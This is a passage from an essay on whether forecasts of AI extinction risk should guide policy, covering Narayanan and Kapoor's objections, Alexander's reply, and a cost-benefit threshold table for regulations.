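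A forecaster's track record is a poor test of how well they estimate very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Even so, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that she was the worse forecaster under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

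They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report the top of her range, because her penalty has no limit if she gives zero to something that then happens. This last point is weaker than the others. They concede in a note that a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the average of her range, and the average is the right figure to use in a decision. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million, her overall probability of catastrophe is about 0.5 per cent.

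The two also argue from political principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that "a forecaster with a good record said 3 per cent" is not such a reason. They would use forecasts only for questions whose answers can later be checked, such as the effect of AI on jobs, and choose policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

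A commenter on their essay also objected that estimates of AI risk rarely specify what people will do about it. The chance that an asteroid will kill everyone is lower if we count attempts to deflect it, but it would be a mistake to cancel those attempts because the chance is low. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid without considering human action, but they cannot do this for AI, because people create the danger and companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. Two forecasters who say 1 per cent and 10 per cent may agree about the technology and disagree only about how carefully people will handle it.

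The usual reply is that a decision needs some estimate, even a bad one. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander criticises the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, they would have no base rate or theory to go on, but nobody would conclude that the danger was zero. He thinks people who cannot prove a claim either way have to make a best guess, and he put the chance of extinction by AI at 33 per cent. His argument shows that ignorance does not justify a low estimate, but the argument does not justify 33 per cent either.

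A government that never names a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a rule costs C and would cut the chance p of a catastrophe by a share s, and that the catastrophe would cost L. The rule is worth its cost if

p > C / (s × L)

The thresholds below assume that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and that the rule would halve its probability.

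| Cost of the rule | Probability above which it is worth the cost |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 trillion | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 20% |

If we use the tournament's extinction figures for p, the median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support the cheapest rule and oppose the most expensive one, and would disagree only about the middle one. Someone who took Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000, would oppose all three. Extinction would cost far more than $100 trillion, which would lower every threshold, and policymakers would have to decide how much more before using the figures. For cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more without changing the decision. Decisions about restrictions that would delay the whole technology depend much more on the exact number, and Narayanan and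 Kapoor's objection is strongest there.

The formula also assumes that the rule reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If so, s is negative and the rule is a mistake however probable the catastrophe is. Another commenter replied that people who think the risk is too uncertain to estimate cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it either, and that they should look for policies that would also do good if the risk turned out to be high.
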